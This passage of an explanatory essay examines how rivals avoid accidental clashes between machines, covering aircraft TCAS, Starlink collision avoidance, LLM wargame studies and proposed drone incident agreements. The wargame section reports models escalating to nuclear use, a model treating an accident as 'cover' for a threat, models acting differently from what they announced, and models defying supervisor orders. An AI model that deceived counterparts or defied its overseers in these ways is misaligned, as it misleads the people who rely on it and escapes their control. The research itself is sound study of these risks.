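A state could set limits for its own machines, as the Chicago exchange paused its own market in 2010. For example, the state could program its drones to withdraw after firing a fixed number of shots and wait for a person to approve more. This needs no neutral operator, but the state that stops first takes a risk that exchanges avoid by halting together.

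A missile strike cannot be cancelled after it lands, and the nearest equivalent is to pay for the damage. This is easier to imagine for uncrewed systems than for crewed ones, because a drone has a price. Rivals could agree in advance to pay for any drone they destroy by mistake and let a neutral examiner decide which losses qualify. Payment would not bring back a crew or return territory that one side took before the halt.

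## Automatic collision avoidance among aircraft and satellites

Airliners avoid each other without a central operator that can stop them all at once. Most carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which detects nearby aircraft and issues instructions to climb or descend. It also exchanges messages with the other aircraft's system so that the two don't both climb or both descend. This coordination takes seconds and works even if the airlines are rivals and their governments are enemies. Satellites have no equivalent system, although more than 15,000 active ones now orbit the Earth and the largest fleet already steers automatically.

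### How two airliners choose different directions

TCAS sends out radio interrogations about once a second, and the transponders on nearby aircraft reply with their altitude. The delay before each reply gives the distance. From a series of replies, the system works out how fast the gap is closing, and it estimates the time to closest approach, known as tau:

tau = range / closing speed

If two aircraft are 10 km apart and closing at 500 metres per second, tau is 20 seconds.

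The aircraft collision avoidance system TCAS gives two levels of warning, according to slides by the US aviation regulator, the FAA. Both depend on tau, the estimated time until the aircraft are closest. When tau falls to between 20 and 48 seconds, depending on the system's sensitivity setting, TCAS issues a traffic advisory, and the crew should look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre. At 15 to 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb or descend. Tau is a poor guide when aircraft converge slowly. Two aircraft closing at 10 metres per second would be only 350 metres apart when tau reached 35 seconds, so TCAS also uses a distance threshold of up to 1.1 nautical miles, or about two kilometres. It gives no resolution advisory if it calculates that the aircraft will pass far enough apart horizontally.

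Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude, 20 seconds from collision. Each crew takes five seconds to react and then climbs or descends at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. In the remaining 15 seconds, each aircraft moves 375 feet vertically. If one climbs and the other descends, they pass 750 feet apart, but if both climb, they are still at the same altitude.

When two aircraft are at risk of colliding, the first system to choose between climbing and descending sends the other a message ruling out the same choice. If both choose simultaneously and their choices clash, the aircraft with the higher transponder address, a unique identifying number, reverses its choice. The address has no bearing on which aircraft is in the right. Climbing and descending are about equally acceptable to an airline, so neither airline has much reason to dispute the tie-break.

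### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a DHL Boeing 757 and a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. According to SKYbrary, both were following valid clearances. The Swiss controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, TCAS issued commands for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

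The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS. One of the Tupolev's pilots pointed out that "it says 'climb'", but another replied that the controller was "guiding us down", and they kept descending. A transcript from the BFU, Germany's accident investigator, shows that TCAS issued the Tupolev a command to climb faster eight seconds before impact. By then both aircraft had lost about 1,100 feet, and they collided at 34,890 feet. All 71 people aboard died, according to the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

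Either the controller's plan or the TCAS plan would probably have worked if both crews had followed it. If both had ignored TCAS, the Tupolev would have descended while the Boeing stayed level. The controller did not know about either crew's instructions from TCAS, because the system sent him nothing, and the Boeing's crew reported their descent by radio only seconds before the impact.

The final report directed its widest criticism at Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the investigators also faulted ambiguous International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) rules, which national regulators and equipment makers had interpreted differently. ICAO has since made clear that crews should follow TCAS when it conflicts with a controller's instructions. American crews already did so, according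 to Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes guidance warning that a crew that doesn't respond to an advisory "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation".

Engineers also changed the software. An FAA booklet explains that version 7.1 is better at reversing its instructions in a "vertical chase", when both aircraft are climbing or both descending, as happened over Überlingen. This gives a crew that follows its instructions some protection if the other crew does not.

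Autonomous craft would have no pilot to hesitate, but a distant commander might still be able to override the machine, as a controller can overrule a collision-avoidance system when a pilot obeys the controller instead. If two rival drones had agreed that one would climb and the other descend, a conflicting order to one of them could cause a collision like the one at Überlingen. A protocol would have to bar overrides in the last seconds or send them to the other craft as well. Militaries may resist the first option because it limits command, and the second because it reveals their orders to a rival.

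The system also depends on every aircraft having a working transponder and a crew willing to keep it on. In 2006 a business jet and a Boeing 737 collided over Brazil, killing all 154 people on the airliner. The jet's transponder was not transmitting, so neither crew received a warning.

### How a Starlink satellite decides to move

Two satellites in low orbit can approach each other at 15 kilometres per second. A 20-second warning would come when they were 300 kilometres apart, but their thrusters are too weak to do much in that time, so they have to move hours earlier. Speeding up by one centimetre per second raises a satellite's orbit slightly and lengthens each lap, so after 12 hours it is about 1.3 kilometres behind where it would have been. Satellite operators therefore usually have time to talk to each other if they know whom to call, whereas pilots do not.

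SpaceX's Starlink satellites decide for themselves whether to manoeuvre, using tracking data from the US Space Force, according to *Starlink close encounters decrease despite ever-growing number of satellites*. The decision rests mainly on a calculated probability of collision. Let R be the combined radius of the two satellites, d the distance by which they should miss, and σ the uncertainty about their relative position. If R is much smaller than σ and the error is equally large in each direction, the probability is roughly:

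P ≈ (R² / 2σ²) × e^(−d²/2σ²)

If R is 10 metres and d is 500 metres, the probability is about 2 in 100 million when the uncertainty is 100 metres. Increasing the uncertainty to 200 metres raises the probability to about 5 in 100,000, nearly 3,000 times as high, although the predicted paths are the same.

In a July report to US regulators, SpaceX (2026) gave its threshold as 3 in 10 million, compared with an industry standard of 1 in 10,000. In the example with 200 metres of uncertainty, a Starlink satellite would move and most other operators' satellites would not. SpaceX also uses criteria based on the miss distance itself.

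Starlink satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026, or about 1,140 a day. *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* puts the total for the year to May at more than 355,000, which leaves about 148,000 for the previous six months. The increase of roughly 40% between the two periods partly reflects a larger fleet and more traffic. Counts over longer periods are hard to compare because SpaceX has made its threshold for manoeuvring stricter.

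Most of these manoeuvres were made to avoid very unlikely collisions. If every encounter had been exactly at the threshold, ignoring all 207,152 would have carried about a 6% chance of a collision. The true figure must be higher, because some encounters were much riskier, but SpaceX doesn't publish the distribution of risks. Hugh Lewis, who studies orbital traffic, thinks the company is "doing an excellent job" but still worries about the growing risk.

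### Why two careful satellites can collide

Each of these calculations assumes that the other satellite will keep to its predicted path. Suppose satellite A is due to pass 100 metres below satellite B. A has to climb periodically to make up for air resistance, so its software raises it by 600 metres, to pass 500 metres above B. B's software, which has not received A's plan, raises B by 500 metres. Either manoeuvre alone would have been safe, but together they put both satellites 600 metres above A's original path, and they collide.

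The satellites could avoid this by exchanging plans, as airliners do, or by agreeing that one will stay on course. In practice, SpaceX usually moves its satellite. When another operator's satellite has to pass through Starlink's orbits, that operator is often responsible for avoiding a collision well in advance, and SpaceX takes over closer to the encounter. The two therefore never plan to move at the same time, and SpaceX can still act if the other operator's manoeuvre fails or falls short. Outside such agreements, other operators' satellites moved to avoid Starlink satellites fewer than 20 times in six months.

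This is generous of SpaceX, but it also benefits the company, which has thousands of satellites to protect and software that can move them easily. The arrangement may not last once other large fleets also avoid collisions automatically. *Space Stability Is Strategic Stability* (Samson, 2026) reports that China is building two networks, Guowang and Qianfan, of about 13,000 and 15,000 satellites. These satellites must pass through the orbits of American ones to reach their operating heights.

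Predictions also go out of date quickly. SpaceX publishes new flight paths every hour, but the US military checks submitted paths for possible collisions only every eight hours. In a January 2026 editorial, China Daily complained that each Starlink manoeuvre instantly invalidates the previously published orbit (copied in Altagrove's *China, with recent ITU filings for 200,000 satellites, calls for greater transparency*). SpaceX has the same complaint about other operators, and recorded about 164,000 close approaches in six months that came within four hours of another satellite's unannounced manoeuvre, according to WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026).

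### Disputes over who should have moved

In September 2019 the European Space Agency (ESA) raised the orbit of its wind-measuring satellite, Aeolus, to avoid a Starlink satellite. Five days earlier the two operators had put the risk at about 1 in 50,000 and agreed that neither needed to move. New US military data then raised the estimate to about 1 in 600. SpaceX said a fault in its paging system had kept its staff from seeing the later messages. No rule required either side to give way, so ESA moved its own satellite.

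SpaceX and its competitor OneWeb gave conflicting accounts of a close approach between a Starlink satellite and a OneWeb satellite in April 2021. OneWeb said that SpaceX had switched off its automatic avoidance system and left OneWeb to move its own satellite. SpaceX later told US regulators that OneWeb had asked it to switch the system off, and that there had been no near miss. Switching it off looks negligent if OneWeb did not ask, but was sensible if it did, because OneWeb could then plan around a satellite that would stay on its path.

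In March 2021, NASA and SpaceX agreed that when their satellites risk colliding, Starlink satellites would move out of the way and NASA's would hold their course. NASA gave up the freedom to dodge in return for knowing what SpaceX's satellites would do. The rule is similar to the one for crossing ships, except that the same party always gives way.

China had no such agreement. In December 2021 it told the United Nations that its crewed space station had made emergency manoeuvres that July and October to avoid Starlink satellites, according to The Space Review's *The Starlink-China Space Station near-collision*. China said the second satellite had been manoeuvring continuously, and that it didn't know the satellite's manoeuvring strategy. The United States replied that the satellites had not passed close enough to endanger the station, and that China had never contacted it about them.

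Both accounts could be true. A satellite on a safe path may still look dangerous to a station's controllers if they cannot predict its next move, and they have good reason to be more cautious with people on board. But the lack of a phone call weakens China's complaint, since a warning might have led SpaceX to explain or pause its manoeuvres.

On 10 December 2025, a Chinese rocket released nine satellites for Chinese and international customers. Michael Nicolls, who runs Starlink, said that one came within about 200 metres of a Starlink satellite at an altitude of 560 kilometres and that nobody had coordinated the deployment with SpaceX. The launch company, CAS Space, replied that it had checked for known satellites before launch, as its procedures require. It added that if the approach happened about 48 hours after the satellites separated from the rocket, its mission was already over and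 the satellites' owners were responsible for coordination.

In *Chinese operators respond after SpaceX flags satellite close approach*, Ma also quotes Cao Meng of Emposat, a Chinese company that tracked nearly all the satellites. Cao doubted the 200-metre figure because Americans had to measure the Chinese satellite's position from outside. Cao's point about accuracy is fair, but the owner could have removed the doubt by publishing the satellite's path.

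The incident occurred in a known gap in coverage. Pre-launch checks stop covering satellites soon after their release, and the US military may take from a day to several weeks to identify and track each new one. SpaceX deals with this by releasing its own satellites at about 300 kilometres, below most others, and submitting their paths within hours. A rule requiring all operators to submit paths that quickly would probably have helped in December.

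### What the operators and governments have arranged

The US military sends warnings of close approaches to all operators, including Chinese and Russian ones, but nobody has to act on them. In 2014 China asked for the first time to receive such information directly through a military channel, according to Defense News' *China US Space Relations See Small But Important Step* (2014). American and Chinese officials discussed space traffic at a conference in 2023, but SpaceNews reported that they had no plans to meet again. The Wolf Amendment, a US law, also prevents most direct dealings between NASA and Chinese state bodies, according to *China reached out to NASA to avoid a potential satellite collision*.

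For years, NASA would email its Chinese counterpart to ask it to hold its satellite still while NASA manoeuvred around it. NASA often got no answer, and once the Chinese satellite moved anyway, luckily without harm. Around the start of October 2025, the Chinese agency wrote first: "We recommend that you hold still and we'll do the maneuver." The Space Review's *Opening lines of communications for space safety* reports that Alvin Drew, NASA's director of space sustainability, said this had never happened before.

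The message contained a shared forecast of the encounter and a proposal about who would give way, both of which the two patrol boats in disputed water lack. But it was only one email about one encounter, and two months later SpaceX and the Chinese companies were arguing about the December launch. SpaceNews' *China and U.S. take initial steps toward space-traffic coordination* adds that Chinese satellite operators had also begun contacting OneWeb and SpaceX.

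Companies have gone further than governments where they have a strong interest in each other's safety. SpaceX and Amazon compete to sell satellite internet, but they share flight paths and manoeuvre plans and check their orbits against each other. Josef Koller, Amazon's head of space safety, said the problem was reaching other operators. About 1,500 working satellites pass through Amazon's planned orbits, and the company had contact details for only half of them. When it phoned the Korean operator of one satellite about a possible collision, the person who answered thought the call was about an Amazon order.

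China's state-owned SatNet, which is building Guowang, told a meeting of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) in October 2025 that it would support binding rules on sharing satellite positions and manoeuvres. SpaceX and two other Western operators took a similar view, according to Altagrove's *China's SatNet operator joins Starlink, Kuiper (maybe), Eutelsat OneWeb and Telesat*. SatNet seems to want such rules because dodging uses fuel, shortens satellites' lives and disrupts the links between them, as Xu writes for the company in *Sustainable space*. SatNet has about 100 satellites in orbit and plans more than 12,000, so it expects these problems to grow considerably.

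The ITU allocates radio frequencies and has no formal mandate over collisions. Giving it power to punish operators would be controversial. *Toward a global STC system in the era of large constellations* (2026) finds that China still has no dedicated policy on space traffic coordination, though its domestic rules are developing. Russia's space agency said in July 2026 that it and NASA would coordinate their satellite fleets in more detail, according to AiF's *Роскосмос и NASA начнут координацию спутников для избежания столкновений* (2026).

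By October 2026, Starlink had encountered about 650 other manoeuvring satellites that year, and only about half of their operators shared flight paths. At a conference in Turkey, Nicolls showed a chart of the operators that refused to share theirs. Sayers (2026), in *SpaceXAI's Plan To Deal With Starlink Collisions Is Facing An International Obstacle*, reports that Chinese and Russian organisations stood out on the chart, which also included some American, European and Japanese ones.

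### When the data is missing or false

Rivals in aviation and spaceflight share an unusually strong interest in avoiding collisions. Neither airline gains from a collision, and a crash in orbit harms even operators who had no part in it. When a working American satellite hit a dead Russian one in 2009, the collision left around 2,000 fragments large enough to track. An airliner's transponder automatically shares its position with rivals' aircraft, and TCAS coordinates which aircraft climbs and which descends, while satellite operators share position data voluntarily and have to agree on who moves.

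Missing data can even make an encounter look safe. In the earlier formula, if the uncertainty grows from 200 metres to 20 kilometres, the probability falls to about 1 in 8 million, below even SpaceX's threshold, only because the satellite's position is less certain. That may be one reason to use miss distance as well. Bad data causes similar problems. SpaceX reports that some operators publish physically impossible paths and others understate their uncertainty. If an operator claims 100 metres of uncertainty when the true figure is 200, the calculated risk falls below the level that calls for a manoeuvre.

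A rival can cause the same problems deliberately by jamming signals. TCAS cannot coordinate with an aircraft whose replies it cannot receive, and a satellite that loses its GPS signal cannot determine its position as accurately. False signals may be worse, because they can trigger a manoeuvre. The false signals about HMS Defender affected ship tracking, but a convincing false aircraft could make an airliner climb or descend for no reason. In orbit, a rival could publish false paths to make Starlink satellites waste fuel, which would be easier if the satellites used a more cautious threshold for manoeuvring.

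Military satellites complicate collision avoidance because their owners want to hide where they are going. The United States omits the orbits of its classified satellites from its public catalogue. From December 2025 to May 2026, Starlink satellites moved 1,057 times, or about six times a day, to avoid one Chinese government satellite, Yaogan-36 04C. Yaogan satellites are widely thought to do military reconnaissance. SpaceX can avoid such a satellite without its owner's help as long as the satellite keeps to a steady path that others can track, but it would lose that ability if the satellite manoeuvred without notice.

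Some satellites also come close deliberately. In late November 2026, two Chinese satellites, Shiyan-32 02 and 03, were flying in a sustained close formation in an orbit full of Starlinks, according to Integrity Flash's *CHINA PRACTICES SUSTAINED RENDEZVOUS OPERATIONS IN A STARLINK-DOMINATED ORBIT* (2026). They were approaching each other, so rivals had no cause to complain, but the same skill could be used to repair, inspect or shadow another country's satellite. Samson warns that operators might take preemptive steps against a satellite they suspect, which could escalate a conflict nobody intended. A rule about who gives way would help little against a deliberate approach, because the threatened satellite could move and the other could follow it until one of them ran out of fuel.

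## Simulated crises with machines and AI models as players

There is no public record of two armed autonomous fleets meeting in a crisis, so researchers have to simulate one. In the first simulations, people commanded imaginary machines. In most later experiments, large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, have played the leaders of rival states. These experiments have produced plenty of evidence about how models escalate but much less about what would restrain them.

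### RAND's wargame with "thinking machines"

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame in which players commanded forces that included AI and autonomous systems. Players could set how independently their systems acted and changed the setting during the conflict to show resolve. The speed of the autonomous systems then led to inadvertent escalation.

Switching a weapon to automatic can work like holding course in a game of Chicken, but only if the rival knows about the switch. Otherwise the player accepts the danger without deterring the rival.

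RAND also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. It made that forecast before models could interpret diplomatic notes, but the forecast may still hold for software that receives only radar tracks. RAND called the study exploratory, and a single game cannot show whether slower machines would have avoided the escalation.

### Eight nations run by one model

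*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known early experiment with language models, in which one model played all eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The team ran each of five models, all now obsolete, ten times in each of three starting situations.

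All five models escalated at first, even when the simulation began without an attack, and none significantly de-escalated over the two weeks. About 7% of the actions taken by GPT-4-Base, which lacked the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, were nuclear attacks. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched no nuclear attacks in the main runs.

The team scored each action on its own scale: −2 for de-escalation, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear attack. This scale can give a non-violent model a higher score than a violent one. With no initial conflict, GPT-4 averaged 9.78 without any violent acts, while Llama 2 averaged 4.44 despite sometimes attacking and occasionally using nuclear weapons. GPT-4 took roughly three times as many actions, so its milder ones added up. The team also published separate counts of violent and nuclear actions,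 which are easier to interpret.

### Payne's nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, used newer models and a longer contest between two players. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two invented nuclear powers through 21 games, totalling 329 turns. All three models are well behind the strongest public ones of December 2026, which are GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4.

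Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved simultaneously. The side that chose the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side with a large enough lead won the game.

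At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear strike. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of all nuclear-level moves, including threats, and after 18% of moves at or above tactical use. King's College London's *Shall we play a game* and Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) both report 25% as the de-escalation rate after actual use.

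Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, credit Payne with more careful caveats than most of the headlines. Another critique, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that even the most aggressive model chose tactical nuclear use or worse in at most 11% of its actions. That is compatible with the 95% figure, which is a share of games, because each game includes many actions. If two players each used a nuclear weapon on 11% of turns, independently, about 90% of ten-turn games would include nuclear use. The share of games is the better guide to whether a crisis would stay non-nuclear.

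Payne also simulated accidents. The program sometimes replaced a model's action with an action up to three rungs higher on the escalation ladder, and only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended. Accidents occurred in 86% of games. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, and in two of these cases an accident caused the last step. Before the accident, GPT-5.2 had deliberately chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and a broad nuclear campaign in the other.

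Some models used their accidents to their advantage. Claude reasoned that one of its accidents, which its opponent took for a deliberate move, "may actually provide cover" for the nuclear threat Claude was planning. A forum for explaining accidents does little good if the side that had the accident prefers to keep its rival uncertain.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour the most. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight games with a deadline. In one of these, it built a record of restraint over 18 turns, then chose the broad nuclear campaign on the last turn before the deadline. This fits the earlier compliance condition, in which a player gains by cheating once the next round stops mattering. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so other details may have contributed.

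### Whether the game rewarded escalation

No model chose any of the eight available concessions. Zhao, a scholar quoted in TechSpot's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, suggests that models may not understand stakes as people do. The rules are a simpler explanation. A side that conceded would lose territory unless its opponent conceded at least as much, and the game gave no reward for peace. The prompts also described one leader as unpredictable and dramatic, and in some, the aggressor was told that its opportunity might not come again.

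Payne replies that the same profiles led to very different play and that each model took both roles. This shows that the models differ, but comparing them would not reveal a rule that pushed all three towards escalation. Payne has better evidence in a game GPT-5.2 played against itself, where neither side went beyond nuclear signalling for 40 turns, although one was slowly losing territory. So the rules encouraged escalation but did not make it inevitable.

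League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected escalation after reading Rivera and Payne. In their game, two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute went several turns without war, although they staged nuclear demonstrations. The researchers then raised the stakes by giving one side new tactical nuclear weapons.

### The same questions, asked five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions instead of a contest. The team, from CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios and varied the country and wording. Eight models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and five open models) answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. The group was stronger than Payne's but older than the leading models of late 2026.

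In the crisis questions, no model chose nuclear use in more than 2% of answers, though 8% to 22% of answers were nuclear threats. Both studies tested GPT-5.2, which used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games in Payne's study. A game contains many decisions, which explains part of the gap, and a single question has no opponent who could exploit restraint.

Dramatic wording about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a nuclear strike increased nuclear choices by at most 8 percentage points. Changing the country from the United States to North Korea raised them from 10% to 31%, which may partly reflect real differences in doctrine.

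The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The owner of such a system could not honestly promise a rival that it would respond in a particular way.

Other questions were about whether to cooperate with an arms control agreement. Gemini and the Chinese model GLM refused about 70% of the time, while GPT-5.2 cooperated in 56% of its answers. When the researchers reran a few of these questions and allowed models to reject both options, the models did so in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation each time. The yes-or-no format had hidden a preference for the kind of reciprocity that supported INCSEA.

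Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. A 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. Those models belong to the same generation as Rivera's, so the comparison needs repeating with newer models.

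### Letting the players talk

Few experiments have added or removed a safeguard and measured the effect, and most of those tested communication. When Rivera and colleagues removed messages between nations, average escalation did not change significantly in any of the three models they tested. With only ten runs per condition, they could have missed a moderate effect.

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), two players, run by GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini or a version of Claude Sonnet or Gemini, repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing. Any attack ended the game, and the payoffs followed the order of a prisoner's dilemma. Without messages, 52 of 80 games ended in war, compared with 34 of 80 when players could post public messages.

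First-period wars fell from 51 to 33, which accounts for the whole decline in wars. Players could not read each other's messages until the following period, so the content of the messages cannot have caused the decline. The prospect of exchanging messages, or simply their mention in the prompt, seems to have made the models more likely to wait. Chupilkin instead credits signalling and reciprocity.

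The message channel did not protect players who held back. Wars in which both sides attacked fell from 27 to 7, but one-sided attacks went from 25 to 27. In about a third of the games with messages, one player did nothing and the other attacked.

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, delivered the messages before each move, as a working hotline would. They paired small models in 19,200 games of four kinds, including the prisoner's dilemma. The messages were not binding, but they raised the rate of cooperative choices by about 18 to 23 percentage points. They also reduced how often players changed their action between rounds, from 64% of the time to 19%.

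A steadier machine is easier for a rival to anticipate. But without messages, two of the four models switched choices almost every round, even in a game where one choice was always better. Much of the improvement with messages may therefore have come from correcting this quirk of small models.

None of these channels required honesty. In Payne's games, Claude's announcements matched its actions 84% of the time at low levels of escalation. At middle levels, its actions exceeded its announcements 70% of the time. A rival's honesty on a hotline about minor incidents may therefore be a poor guide to what it will do in a serious crisis.

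### Instructions, deadlines and orders

An owner can also tell a model to be careful. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) repeated part of Rivera's experiment with a small model, Mistral-7B, running each version ten times. Asking the model to write down de-escalation strategies before it acted cut the average escalation score by 57%. Nuclear actions fell from an average of 0.08 per nation in each simulation to zero. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is, cut the score by up to 48%.

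Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They chose a model with little safety training as a hard test, but ten runs of one small model are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. Their scores also still rose over the two weeks, though less than before.

All eight nations received the same cautious instruction, so the experiment shows what happens when every nation complies. It did not measure whether a nation would gain over its rivals by dropping the instruction, or whether caution kept any nation from achieving its objectives. Payne's open-ended games suggest that caution might do so, because opponents learned that GPT-5.2 would hold back and took territory from it.

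Chupilkin tested the effect of a known ending, though no experiment here imposed a delay. Every game had a limit of ten periods. When the players knew this, all 80 games ended in war, and three-quarters of these wars began in the first period. Many models reasoned backwards from the last period, concluding that restraint would be pointless then and therefore in every earlier period. A temporary ceasefire or agreement with a fixed end date could create a similar temptation, although real states usually expect to deal with each other afterwards.

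Most of the evidence on human control concerns orders, which work only if the model obeys them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes a 2025 study of 12 models by Xu and colleagues, in which models defied their supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes in simulations. The model's obedience matters less if the weapon physically cannot fire until a person approves, as with a trading halt.

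### How far a chat model is from a weapon

Models may behave differently if they recognise that a crisis is simulated. Rivera and colleagues told their models that their actions had real consequences, then repeated the runs with a sentence saying that the scenario was purely a simulation. Average escalation did not change significantly, though GPT-3.5 may have taken fewer violent or nuclear actions. This is somewhat reassuring about models from 2023, but current models are probably better at recognising a test.

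A stronger objection is that these simulations differ from the conditions a fielded weapon faces. A drone's firing software may have a fraction of a second to act, while Payne's models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning over 329 turns. These experiments are therefore better evidence about a model that advises a commander than about the software on a patrol boat. Such evidence is still useful because US national security agencies have begun using language models. But Jensen and colleagues warn that a deployed system with added instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the model alone, so it needs separate testing.

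### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a treaty, an enforced delay or a required human approval restrains AI players. Payne's accidents would be a good starting point, because they show whether a rival retaliates for something nobody ordered. Two models could each command armed boats in disputed water, first without any safeguard and then with one of these:

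- a line on which each side can explain an incident before the other moves
- the same line, plus a log that the other side can check
- a fixed pause after any shot
- a person who must approve each shot

Researchers could count how often an accident led to retaliation and how often a deliberate attacker used the safeguard to lie or gain time. In some games, only one side should follow the rule. Comparing each side's gains when both comply, one cheats or both cheat would give rough values for R, T and P in the compliance condition.

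To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the retaliation rate from 10% to 5%, a standard test needs about 430 accidents under each set of rules, so ten runs would be far too few. Simulating that many accidents would cost little with models playing both sides. Testing human approval would cost more because real people would have to play the approvers. Models could not replace them, since the main doubt is whether a person under pressure would question the machine's advice or simply accept it.

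## The proposed agreement on autonomous incidents

No agreement yet governs encounters between armed drones from rival states. The best-known proposal is an "international autonomous incidents agreement", which Horowitz and Scharre outlined in their 2021 report for CNAS as a modern counterpart to INCSEA. Because a rival cannot inspect a drone's code, the agreement would set rules only for conduct that others can see.

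### How the proposal developed

Horowitz and Scharre sketched an agreement for others to study but said they were not specifically advocating it. It included rules of the road for autonomous craft, advance information about deployments in disputed areas, and a way for the two militaries to consult, perhaps through a hotline. The agreement would not have to be legally binding, but governments would probably need to write it down so that everyone knew what to expect. The general idea drew some Chinese interest. Zhou Bo, the Chinese officer who had welcomed the 2014 US–China memorandum, argued in February 2020 for confidence-building measures on military AI, using INCSEA as his example.

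Kahn (2023), in *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare*, focused more on what happens after an accident, and argued that states need a procedure for when an autonomous system does harm, so that they are not drawn into a conflict they do not want. The time seemed right for this because armies were starting to use the technology but its final form was not yet settled.

Shugart's 2024 report for CNAS turned the idea into specific measures for the United States and China. CNAS first discussed a draft at a workshop in Washington. *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* is an attendee's account from Founders Pledge, a philanthropic group that helped fund the project. It reports that one participant believed people had spent more hours on such measures that day than in all the time before.

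The 2024 version covers all uncrewed craft in the air and at sea, including those steered remotely, because a rival cannot tell them from autonomous craft at a distance. Heavy jamming might reveal the difference, since a drone that depends on its operator may stop working properly, but Founders Pledge notes that the fighting would already have begun by then.

Another proposal starts with regular meetings instead of rules. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* draws on experience from the US–China maritime safety talks to recommend a standing forum with a narrow agenda.

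### What a rival can check

The CNAS report separates the things a rival could check from those it could not:

| Possible to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|
| Position, speed and altitude of a craft in view | How many craft are in an area, since small ones are easy to hide |
| Markings and lights | Whether a person or software is steering |
| Voice and digital broadcasts, by comparing them with radar and other sensors | The rules for when the craft will fire |
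| Everyday conduct towards other craft | How the owner will react to losing it |
| For some craft, whether they carry weapons and of what type | Whether it carries a nuclear weapon |
| | Which state owns it, and whether a contractor operates it |

Even when a rule covers visible conduct, observers may be able to prove violations but not compliance. Photographs of a forbidden area, for example, can prove that an armed boat entered it but not that every armed boat stayed out.

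In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre also suggested marking craft with paint, lights or a radio signal to show how autonomous they are. They compared this to a fighter pilot tipping a wing to show the missiles underneath. The missiles make that signal believable, but a light doesn't prove that a craft is autonomous. In a game of Chicken, an owner would gain by putting such a light on a remotely steered boat, because the rival would think nobody could order it to turn. People could also misread the light, since even operators have sometimes misunderstood what their own automated systems were doing.

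A mark that means only "nobody aboard" would be simpler. But if rivals are more willing to shoot at drones than at crewed craft, an owner might leave the mark off to protect the drone. Close observation would usually show that a small boat had no crew, though perhaps not a large ship at night.

### Where existing agreements stop

The 2014 US–China memorandum defines a military vessel partly by reference to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, whose definition of a warship requires a commanding officer and a crew. An armed drone boat therefore seems to fall outside that definition. Under the memorandum, commanders should not shine lights at a ship's bridge or lasers at its personnel, but Shugart points out that it has no rule against blinding a drone's sensors or jamming its control link. The memorandum also assumes that each vessel can communicate on the usual radio frequencies.

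The 2015 air rules do not clearly apply to uncrewed aircraft and give little guidance for encounters between two of them. CUES mentions uncrewed aircraft but not uncrewed vessels. Rules to fill these gaps are not hard to write, since the American–Russian memorandum on Syria covered drones from the start. But China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026), a summary of that November's review of the encounter rules, mentions no discussion of uncrewed craft.

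The international collision regulations also have gaps. They require every vessel to keep a lookout, which is hard to apply to a boat with nobody aboard. Shugart lists other parts that need revision, including the rules on lights, sound signals, distress calls and the responsibilities of a master or remote operator.

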